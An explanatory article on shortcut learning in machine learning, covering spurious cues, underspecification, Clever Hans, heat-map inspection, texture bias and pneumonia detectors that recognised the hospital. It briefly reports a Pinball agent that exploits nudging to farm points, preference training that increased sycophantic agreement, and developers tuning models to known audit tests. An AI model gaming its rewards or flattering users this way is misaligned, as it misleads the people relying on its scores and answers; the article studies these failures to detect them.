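# Hidden failures in how AI models learn and generalise, and how inspection finds them

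## How a model can pass its tests for the wrong reason

A machine learning model learns its task from examples, and developers judge it by its score on new ones. A high score usually means that the model has learned something useful, but it does not show what. A model can reach the right answers by relying on a feature of the data that merely accompanies them, and it then fails where that feature is missing or accompanies a different answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects such failures from many fields, including a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Another well-known classifier recognised photographs of horses by a caption printed on them. Game-playing agents and chat assistants may learn an unintended goal or habit instead of a visual cue, but ordinary testing misses it for much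 the same reason.

### Training, testing and the random split

Most of these models are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose a developer wants a network to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. She collects photographs, and people label each one "cow" or "camel". A training program runs a batch of photographs through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs differ more from the labels. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process many thousands of times. The network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to the animals.

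A large network can memorise its training photographs, so developers hold back part of the data, normally chosen at random, as a test set and score the finished model on that. This catches memorisation, and the score is a fair estimate of performance on further photographs from the same source. But a random split also means that the test set has the same accidental patterns as the training set. If nine in ten of the collected cows stand on grass, about nine in ten of the test cows do too, and a model that detects grass instead of cows will pass.

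In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, which opens with the cows and camels example, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers often create this situation on purpose. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. The shuffling removed the information that would show which patterns hold from one writer to the next.

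A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later meets. For example, the mix of classes may change, as when a new batch of photographs contains far more camels, or the look of a class may change, as when cows stand on a beach instead of grass. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) formalises the case most relevant here by dividing each input into core features, whose relation to the label stays the same after the shift, and spurious features, whose relation to the label changes. The cow's body is a core feature and the grass is a spurious one. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but is not part of the task.

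Testers distinguish between in-distribution tests, which use new examples from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution tests, which use examples that differ systematically from the training data. Most benchmark scores come from in-distribution tests.

### Four groups of decision rules

Every trained classifier implements a decision rule that maps inputs to answers. Geirhos and colleagues sort these rules into four nested groups. The widest contains all possible rules, most of them useless. The second contains the rules that fit the training data, and the third contains those that also pass an in-distribution test. The innermost group is the intended solution, which also works out of distribution. A shortcut is a rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, because it relies on an unintended cue.

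One demonstration used a small network and simple pictures of white stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with the same layout very well, but when the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing. It had learned to classify the shapes by their position, whereas a person would have used their shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

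| Decision rule | Training pictures | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "star" if there is any white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| Look the picture up in a memorised list | passes | fails | fails |
| Count the white pixels | passes | passes | fails once sizes vary |
| Read the position | passes | passes | fails once positions vary |
| Recognise the shape | passes | passes | passes |

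An out-of-distribution test exposes a shortcut only if it changes the cue the shortcut relies on. If a tester varied the size of the shapes but kept the old layout, the test would catch a network that counts pixels but miss one that relies on their position. The tester therefore needs some idea of what the wrong cue might be, which inspection can provide.

Three of the same researchers stress in The Gradient's *Shortcuts* that position and shape were equally valid solutions under the training conditions, and that only people start with a strong expectation that shape is what matters. The network was therefore not defective, though its design did matter. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

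### Why training favours the cue

In the star pictures, both features predicted the label perfectly. Real features seldom do, and training can favour the cue when it is more accurate than the intended feature. Suppose a model is trained on photographs of cows and camels again, with equal numbers of each. A rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the images. A rule that uses only the animal's shape, which is the intended feature, is right on 85%, because some animals are far away or partly out of view. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, so it pushes the model towards using the background. The background rule also scores ten points higher than the shape rule on the randomly split test set.

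If background and shape go wrong independently of each other, a network that uses both can be no more accurate than one that uses the background alone. The background is right in 95% of images and the shape in 85%, so they disagree in 1,850 of 10,000 images. The background is right in 1,425 of those (10,000 × 0.95 × 0.15) and the shape in 425 (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.85). The most accurate rule therefore follows the background whenever the two disagree, which means it gives the same answer as the background on every image and scores the same 95%. Using the shape as well can only make the model more or less confident in that answer.

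Suppose the photographs now come from somewhere else, where the background has no connection with the animal. The background rule drops to 50%, and so does the rule that combined the two features. The shape rule still scores 85%. A developer who picked the model with the better test score now has one that scores 35 points lower in use than the shape rule.

Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment very close to this. They trained a network to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even perfect digit recognition would score only 75%. They coloured the digits red or green so that the colour matched the label in 80% of one training batch and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test, far below guessing. The same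 kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test. The researchers also tried a training method that favours features with the same relation to the label in both batches, which scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test. This method needs the two batches kept separate, so it can't be used once they have been shuffled together.

Networks sometimes rely on a less accurate cue over a more accurate one, so accuracy only partly explains which cues they use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. They generated artificial data in which the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut feature 85%, but made the shortcut's signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied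 on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. This bias grew with more layers, and purely linear models showed little of it.

They found the same with pictures. A standard image network had to classify images of a circle and a square, each with a colour that partly predicted the label, and it relied on the larger object even when that object's colour was the less reliable predictor. This may be why backgrounds cause so much trouble, since they usually fill more of the picture than the animal does. A cue's availability and reliability are also linked. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and found that it rose with the cue's correlation with the label.

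### Underspecification

Data with the 95% cue push every training run towards the same mistake. In other cases, many different rules fit the training and test data equally well, so the score doesn't show which one the model learned. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification. Which rule the model learns may then depend on details that nobody meant to be important.

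A simple example is an epidemic. In a standard model, the early growth rate of infections equals the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the length of the illness. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day illness gives growth of 0.2 per day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with a two-day illness. Both fit the early case counts equally well, so fitting those counts more carefully can't distinguish them. But the model predicts that the ten-day illness will peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the two-day illness with under 5%.

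D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network widely used to classify images, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. On the ordinary test they were practically interchangeable, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's ordinary score did not reliably predict its score on these images. Copies of a much larger model with far more pretraining data averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but their scores also varied more there than on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points against 0.1.

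When a cue predicts the label better than the intended rule does, as in the coloured digits, a developer must give up some test accuracy to stop the model relying on it. If the problem is instead underspecified, a model that follows the intended rule may score just as well, but it is hard to recognise.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists encountered this problem long before neural networks existed. In 1904 a horse named Hans drew crowds in Berlin by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, believed that the horse could calculate. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for tricks that September and found none. Hans also answered strangers when his owner was away, which made fraud unlikely.

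The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran the experiments that explained the horse's correct answers, which he recorded in his book *Clever Hans* (1911). He had people show Hans cards with numbers on them. When the questioner knew the number, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 tests. When nobody present could see the card, he was right in 8% of 49 tests. Pfungst also tested Hans with blinders on. Hans was right in 89% of the tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not.

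An earlier set of blinders had been too small. In 39 of the 108 tests that used them, nobody could tell whether the horse had peered over the edge, and he answered 72% of those 39 tests correctly. Anyone who counted these as blind tests, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

Pfungst watched the questioners and found the signal. They leaned forward very slightly after asking, and when the taps reached the right number they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly. To confirm this, he made the movements deliberately. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but held still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

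Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to small, unintentional movements by his questioners. Every public performance was an in-distribution test, because a questioner who knew the answer was always present, so more performances of the same kind would not have revealed the cue. Investigators found it by using questioners who didn't know the answer, and then confirmed it by controlling the horse's answers with the cue alone. Researchers still use the name "Clever Hans effect" for shortcuts in neural networks.

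### The training stages of a chat assistant

Chat assistants go through several kinds of training, and any of them can introduce an unintended behaviour. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good example answers to instructions.

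Many systems then go through preference training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the assistant to earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains a newer method, direct preference optimisation, which leaves out the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons.

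The remaining stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct one. The open models OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and verifiable rewards, in that order, but *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) notes that work on reasoning and agents often skips preference training.

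The argument about cows on grass also applies when a reward replaces the labels. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone intended it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model saved after each training stage. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with the user, more than doubled after preference training, and the increase persisted through the final stage.

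### Outputs, internals and training data

Someone who suspects a shortcut can look for it in the model's behaviour, internal computation or training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts the access an auditor might need into nearly the same three categories. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the weights and everything the network computes. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, documentation and other facts about how developers made and deployed the system.

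Output inspection means studying what a model does across chosen inputs, without looking inside it. Testers can compare scores between subgroups of the test data, or score the model on data chosen to differ from the training data. The most targeted method is the counterfactual edit, which changes one aspect of an input to see whether the output changes. Moving a star to another corner of the picture without changing its shape would have shown that the network of Geirhos and colleagues relied on position instead of shape. Nobody can try every input, so the result of output inspection depends on what the tester thinks to try.

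Internal inspection examines a model's weights or its activations, which are the numbers a network computes at its intermediate layers while processing an input. A single layer of a language model may produce thousands of activations for each piece of text, and they are not labelled with what they represent. Two tools help researchers interpret them.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the activations. To build one for the star network, a researcher would record one layer's activations for many pictures, note the position of the shape in each, and train the probe to predict the position from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, that layer contains information about the position. The network may still not use it, because networks carry a good deal of information that has no effect on their answers. A probe also finds only the information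 its builder chose to look for.

A sparse autoencoder needs no such decision in advance. It is a second, simpler network that splits activations into many features, few of them active at once. In a common form, it turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of features f, then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f. It is trained to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σ|fᵢ|. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises having many features active, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it, such as "text in French" or "apology". The name is a guess from examples and can be wrong. With either tool, researchers get stronger evidence by changing the relevant activations and checking whether the output changes too, much as Pfungst did when he controlled his own head movements.

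People can find a cue by inspecting the training data before they train a model. Someone who laid the star and moon pictures side by side would soon notice the corners. But a collection of millions of documents contains countless such regularities, and no one can tell from the data alone which of them a given model learned. Data inspection is often most useful later, when an odd output has raised a suspicion and someone searches the data for its source.

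Casper and colleagues argue that audits restricted to a model's outputs (black-box audits) are too weak, partly because a test set can share the biases of the training data and partly because developers who know the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. They base their argument on a review of available techniques, not on a trial comparing how many faults auditors found with each kind of access. By January 2024, when they wrote, the known outside audits of leading commercial models had relied mainly on black-box access.

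## Image classifiers that read a caption or a texture

Researchers compare image classifiers using PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of everyday things such as people, trains, cars and horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on it. One was a deep neural network pretrained on other images. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches of a picture. Both scored very well on the test set, including on horses, but they recognised horses in different ways.

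The researchers found the difference with heat maps, which mark the parts of an input that contributed most to a model's output. The neural network's heat maps marked the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heat maps mainly marked the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a source tag, a small line of text giving the picture's source. About one fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horse photographs. Few people look through a collection this large picture by picture, and the tag had gone unnoticed.

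The researchers then edited the pictures to check what the heat maps suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" output but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

Four in five of the horse photographs had no tag, so the classifier must have used other cues for most of them. The test photographs came from the same collection, tags included, so the test score did not show that the classifier sometimes relied on the tag.

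### How relevance propagation divides a score

The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that takes a model's output score and divides it among the pixels. Call the list of pixel values x and the model's score for "horse" f(x). Each pixel p receives a share of the score, its relevance Rₚ, and the shares must add up to the whole:

Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

LRP finds the shares by working backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron j passes its relevance Rⱼ back to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

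Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, in the simplest case the activation of i multiplied by the weight of the connection. The fraction is i's share of the total input to j. Neuron i usually feeds several neurons in the next layer, so the outer sum adds up what it receives back from all of them.

Suppose a tiny network has three inputs, the tag, the horse and the grass, and two neurons between them and the output. The score for "horse" is 10, with 8 coming from neuron A and 2 from neuron B. Three quarters of A's input came from the tag and one quarter from the horse, while B's input came half from the horse and half from the grass. The tag's share of the score is 8 × ¾ = 6. The horse gets 8 × ¼ = 2 through A and 2 × ½ = 1 through B, for a total of 3, and the grass gets 2 × ½ = 1. The shares add up to 10, and the tag would be the brightest area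 on a heat map.

An older method, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This shows which changes would raise or lower the model's score for "horse", but not why the model gave the score it did. LRP instead divides the actual score among the pixels. It doesn't require understanding individual neurons, and researchers have adapted it to models that are not neural networks, including Fisher vector classifiers.

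LRP shows only which parts of an image mattered to the classifier. It can highlight the lower left corner, but a person has to look there and recognise a source tag.

### Clustering the heat maps

A person can study a few dozen heat maps, but not one for every picture in a large collection. Averaging them doesn't help much, because a model may use different features in different pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a network that recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of its heat maps showed only that the centre of the picture mattered. An average over all the horse photographs would likewise dilute a cue found in a fifth of them.

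Their alternative, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), sorts the heat maps into groups. It first computes an LRP heat map for every picture being studied, such as all the horse pictures, and shrinks the maps to the same small size and shape. It then uses spectral clustering, which links similar maps more strongly than dissimilar ones and looks for groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

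Researchers estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the links. If the maps formed four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would be larger. Real groups overlap somewhat, so researchers look for a sudden jump between consecutive eigenvalues, called an eigengap. A large jump suggests that the model has several distinct ways of reaching the same answer. Researchers then examine pictures from each group to identify them.

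Nobody has to tell the program which cue to look for. It can put two photographs that got the same answer with the same confidence into different groups, because the relevance was in different places.

SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies to recognise a horse. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. The other two relied on the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones, presumably because the tag ends up in a different part of the resized map.

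SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two models. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by filling in their borders. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand. When they changed the padding method, the network's outputs changed strongly.

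The same team made heat maps for networks that play Atari video games. One network scored above human level at Pinball, but its heat maps showed that it ignored the flippers. It steered the ball towards a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over it indefinitely. A physical pinball machine would have ended the game after a few strong nudges.

In Breakout, where the player uses a ball to break through a wall of bricks, the heat maps changed during training. They first highlighted the ball and the paddle, and later the corners of the field, where the network had learned to dig tunnels through the wall. Good human players also dig these tunnels. Heat maps can reveal an unusual strategy, but people have to judge whether it is a clever solution or a fault.

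### Cues that the user does not suspect

The source tag was easy to recognise once the heat map highlighted it, because it was small, legible and always in a corner. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation methods also work when the user doesn't know what the cue might be. They trained models that verifiably relied on artefacts planted in the training data, so they knew what a correct explanation should show.

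The researchers tested three types of explanation. Feature attribution scores each part of the input, as a heat map does. Concept activation measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the output. Training point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an answer. They found all three ineffective when the user did not already know about the artefact, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

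Heat maps have trouble showing, for example, that a classifier relied on the blur in a background. If the map marks the background, the user will probably suspect the scenery, because nothing in the map indicates that the blur mattered.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that feature attribution sometimes pointed to an artefact in models that did not rely on it. A bright spot on a source tag is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the main evidence that the horse classifier relied on the tag comes from the edited photographs.

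*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reached the milder conclusion that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals. It compares the explanations of models that rely on a spurious signal with those of models that do not. If the two sets differ, the explanations contain information about the signal. But a developer usually has no clean model to compare with the suspect one.

The aeroplane padding fits both findings. The information was in the heat maps, but people reading them one at a time missed it, and clustering the maps revealed it. SpRAy relies on the same maps, so it would probably do little better than a person at finding a cue like blur, which has no specific location in the image.

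### Texture and shape

Texture poses the same difficulty. A horse's coat and its outline occupy almost the same pixels, so a heat map that marks the horse does not show which one the network used. Researchers have therefore studied texture mainly by editing pictures.

Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes how Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the cracked grey skin of an elephant, a bear made of aluminium cans and an aeroplane filled with clock faces. Researchers call these cue-conflict images, because shape and texture indicate different answers. People who saw hundreds of them named the shape almost every time. Four image classifiers tended to name the texture instead, answering "elephant", "can" and "clock".

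Relying on texture is less clearly a fault than relying on a source tag. An elephant's skin is part of the elephant, and its texture is good evidence in ordinary photographs. Relying on it becomes a shortcut when the texture is missing or misleading, as in a silhouette or a view through fog.

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reported experiments indicating that networks could use local shape, meaning short stretches of edge and how they relate to one another. The networks seemed insensitive to global shape, meaning how all the pieces fit together. Texture was about as strong a cue for them as shape.

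*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports a similar test. Its cue-conflict images showed only an object's outer contour, without the shading and shadows that make it look solid. Five top-performing networks identified the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, so they did not favour texture outright. People identified the shape in 87% of trials, but their task was different. The experimenters told people whether to name the shape or the texture, while for the networks they measured the probability given to each answer. Even with both kinds of answer counted as correct, the networks reached only about 61%.

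Cue-conflict tests show which of two cues a network follows when they conflict, but not how much worse it would do without one of them. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) measured this by suppressing one feature at a time and recording how much of its original accuracy a network kept. The results for ResNet-50, the design that D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 times, were as follows.

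| Feature suppressed | Change to the picture | Accuracy kept by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | Smooth the surfaces but keep the edges | 80% |
| Global shape | Cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffle the tiles | 83% |
| Local shape | Cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffle the tiles | 28% |

People saw the same kinds of picture, each for a fifth of a second. The 6 × 6 shuffle also lowered their accuracy the most, but they kept 76% of it.

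The study concludes that these networks do not depend strongly on texture. But its figures support the older finding about global shape, since ResNet-50 lost little when the parts of an object were in the wrong places. Both results can be true if the network relies mostly on local shape, which a test comparing only texture and shape does not measure separately. The 28% somewhat overstates the point, because cutting a picture into 36 tiles also destroys its global shape and adds false edges where the tiles meet.

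Some networks handle global shape much better than others. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 models on pairs of pictures built from the same local textures, arranged differently to show two different objects. A model that relied on texture alone could not get both right. Scores varied widely, and models such as DINOv2, SigLIP2 and EVA-CLIP scored highest. These are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to let distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. They were trained either without labels or on pictures paired with text. When the researchers restricted how far attention could reach, the high-scoring models lost their ability to handle global shape.

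A larger study, led by Biyu J. He of New York University and published in *iScience* in September 2026, tested more than 200 networks against human observers. As Voss (2026) describes in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, the researchers took pictures of things such as cats, butterflies, cars and corn on the cob, and altered the global shape, internal parts and texture independently. When only the global shape was left to go by, the networks consistently did worse than people, whatever their design.

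Researchers disagree about the cause. According to Voss, He's team regards the problem as structural rather than a lack of data or scale. Yet Voss also says the paper's leading hypothesis concerns training, namely that networks learn texture first because it matches the label so reliably in large image collections. The proposed remedies include both new designs and new training data, but the paper does not estimate how much any of them would help.

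*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper from a researcher at the company BrainChip, argues that the bias towards texture comes from the design of convolutional networks, and that those in which information flows only from input to output will keep it however much data they receive. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) instead emphasises large-scale data over architecture. The anagram scores can't settle the matter, because the best-scoring models differed from ordinary convolutional networks in both design and training.

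### Models trained without labels

The horse classifier learned from labels, and the tag helped it predict them. Models can also pick up unintended cues without labels. In unsupervised learning, a model receives only the data and a training task made from the data itself. For example, it may have to produce similar activations for two crops of the same photograph.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examined models that learn what normal examples look like and flag anything that departs from them, such as a damaged part on a production line. The researchers compared heat maps of what each detector had responded to with pictures in which the truly anomalous pixels were marked. Every detector in the study was right for the wrong reason at least some of the time, flagging a damaged part because of something elsewhere in the picture, and each did so in its own way. Combining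 several detectors reduced the problem and improved the results.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) again used LRP-based methods to search for the effect, this time across unsupervised learning more broadly, and found it widespread. The paper warns that the consequences can spread, because many later applications may be built on a single unsupervised model.

A developer often leaves such a model unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its activations, which requires far fewer labelled examples than training a whole network. Suppose the activations record printed text clearly and animals only faintly. Whether a developer uses them to recognise horses, recognise cows or search for similar pictures, text is the easiest information to use, and no classifier can recover details of the animals that the activations have lost.

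Such a fault is also harder to spot in an unsupervised model's training data. With labelled photographs, someone can count how many pictures of each class have a tag, but unlabelled data has no classes to compare. The applications the fault will affect may also not exist yet.

### Where in a network shortcuts lie

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy, 2025) investigated whether shortcuts belong to particular layers. If they do, a developer might be able to repair a faulty model by retraining only those layers. Tsoy compared training on clean data with training on a skewed version, in which a spurious cue encouraged the network to take a shortcut, to estimate how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. The tests used three image collections and four network designs, including both convolutional networks and a transformer.

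The fault was spread throughout the network. Shallow layers, those near the input, mostly encoded the spurious features, while deeper layers mostly lost core features. In the photographs of cows and camels, the early layers would encode the grass and the later ones would discard information about the animal.

Blocking the cue in the early layers would therefore repair only part of the damage, because the later layers would still lack information needed to recognise the animal. The pattern also differed between data sets and architectures. Tsoy concludes that a general repair method will be hard to find, and favours methods designed for a particular data set and architecture.

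## Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

A chest X-ray carries traces of the hospital that made it. Technicians place a small metal marker in the frame to show left or right, scanners from different makers produce different contrast, and each hospital processes and stores images in its own way. These traces have nothing to do with disease, but they can help predict it because some hospitals see far more seriously ill patients than others. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that neural networks use these traces to make predictions.

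The study used 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center supplied 112,120, of which 1.2% showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied 42,396, with pneumonia in 34.2%, and a network of hospitals in Indiana supplied 3,807, with pneumonia in 1.0%. Mount Sinai's rate was so high partly because most of its images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' written reports also used a looser standard, counting cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

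The researchers trained the same kind of convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. No patient had images in both the training and test data. The researchers did not train any pneumonia detector on the Indiana images, so they could use these for external validation, which means testing a model on data from an institution that supplied none of its training data.

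### AUC and the pooling effect

A detector gives each radiograph a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which a score counts as pneumonia. A low threshold catches more of the ill patients but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of ill patients caught against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

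The three networks had these AUCs:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A drop like this can have innocent causes, such as harder cases at the outside hospital, but the internal scores already suggested a problem. The network reached 0.931 only when the researchers pooled the two hospitals' test sets. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained at each single hospital.

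After outside review of their analysis, Zech and colleagues added a model that used no radiographs and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It scored 0.861 on the pooled test.

For example, suppose hospital A has eight patients with pneumonia and two without, and hospital B has two with and eight without. Pairing each of the ten ill patients with each of the ten healthy ones gives 100 pairs. One detector uses only the hospital and scores everyone at A above everyone at B. A second detector does the same, but also uses the radiographs to score the ill patient higher in three quarters of the pairs within each hospital.

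| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Correct, hospital only | Correct, hospital and radiograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| B | A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A | A | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| B | B | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 | 88 |

The first detector has an AUC of 0.80 without any medical knowledge. The second has an AUC of 0.75 at each hospital and 0.88 on the pooled patients. In most pairs in the pooled data, the ill patient is from A and the healthy one is from B, so the hospital alone is enough to order them correctly.

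The real data were similarly lopsided. About 91% of the pneumonia images from the two hospitals came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia. A ranking with only two levels has an AUC of (1 + the share of ill patients in the upper level − the share of healthy patients in the upper level) / 2. With Mount Sinai as the upper level, this gives (1 + 0.91 − 0.20) / 2, or about 0.86, close to the measured 0.861.

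The relevant score for a doctor at Mount Sinai, who needs to know which Mount Sinai patients have pneumonia, is 0.805. The pooled score would suit somebody sorting a mixed set of radiographs from both hospitals. Pooling the training data did not obviously harm the network's performance in Indiana, where it scored higher than both networks trained at a single hospital. However, the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the network's score ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

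### Testing the cause

The pooled score was evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue, but not proof. To test whether a network could tell the hospitals apart, Zech and colleagues first trained one to identify the hospital system instead of the disease. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, over 99.9% in both cases, and 737 of the 771 images from Indiana.

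Heat maps of this network highlighted the metal markers in the corners of the images, but covering the markers would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions and looked at how strongly each one indicated the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images, about 36 regions on average were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. The cue was therefore spread across most of the picture, perhaps in the contrast or the traces of image compression.

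Such cues can also appear in data from a single hospital. Another network identified whether each of 6,254 portable radiographs from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, without a single error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

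These results show that a network can identify the hospital, but not that a network trained to detect pneumonia does so. To test this, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The researchers trained a network on each set and tested it on new patients from the same two hospitals and on the patients from Indiana.

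| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Internal AUC | Indiana AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the disease rates were equal, the internal and external scores were nearly the same. As the rates moved apart in either direction, the internal score rose and the Indiana score fell. Since the researchers had changed only the disease rates, this is strong evidence that the networks had learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia. Each Indiana score is uncertain because it rests on only 39 cases, but the gap between internal and external scores was statistically significant in all four unequal sets.

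### COVID-19 detectors

When COVID-19 arrived, researchers rushed to build detectors for it. Many took their training radiographs of COVID-19 patients from one source and those of other patients from another. This made the problem about as bad as it can be, because any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors to find out what they had learned.

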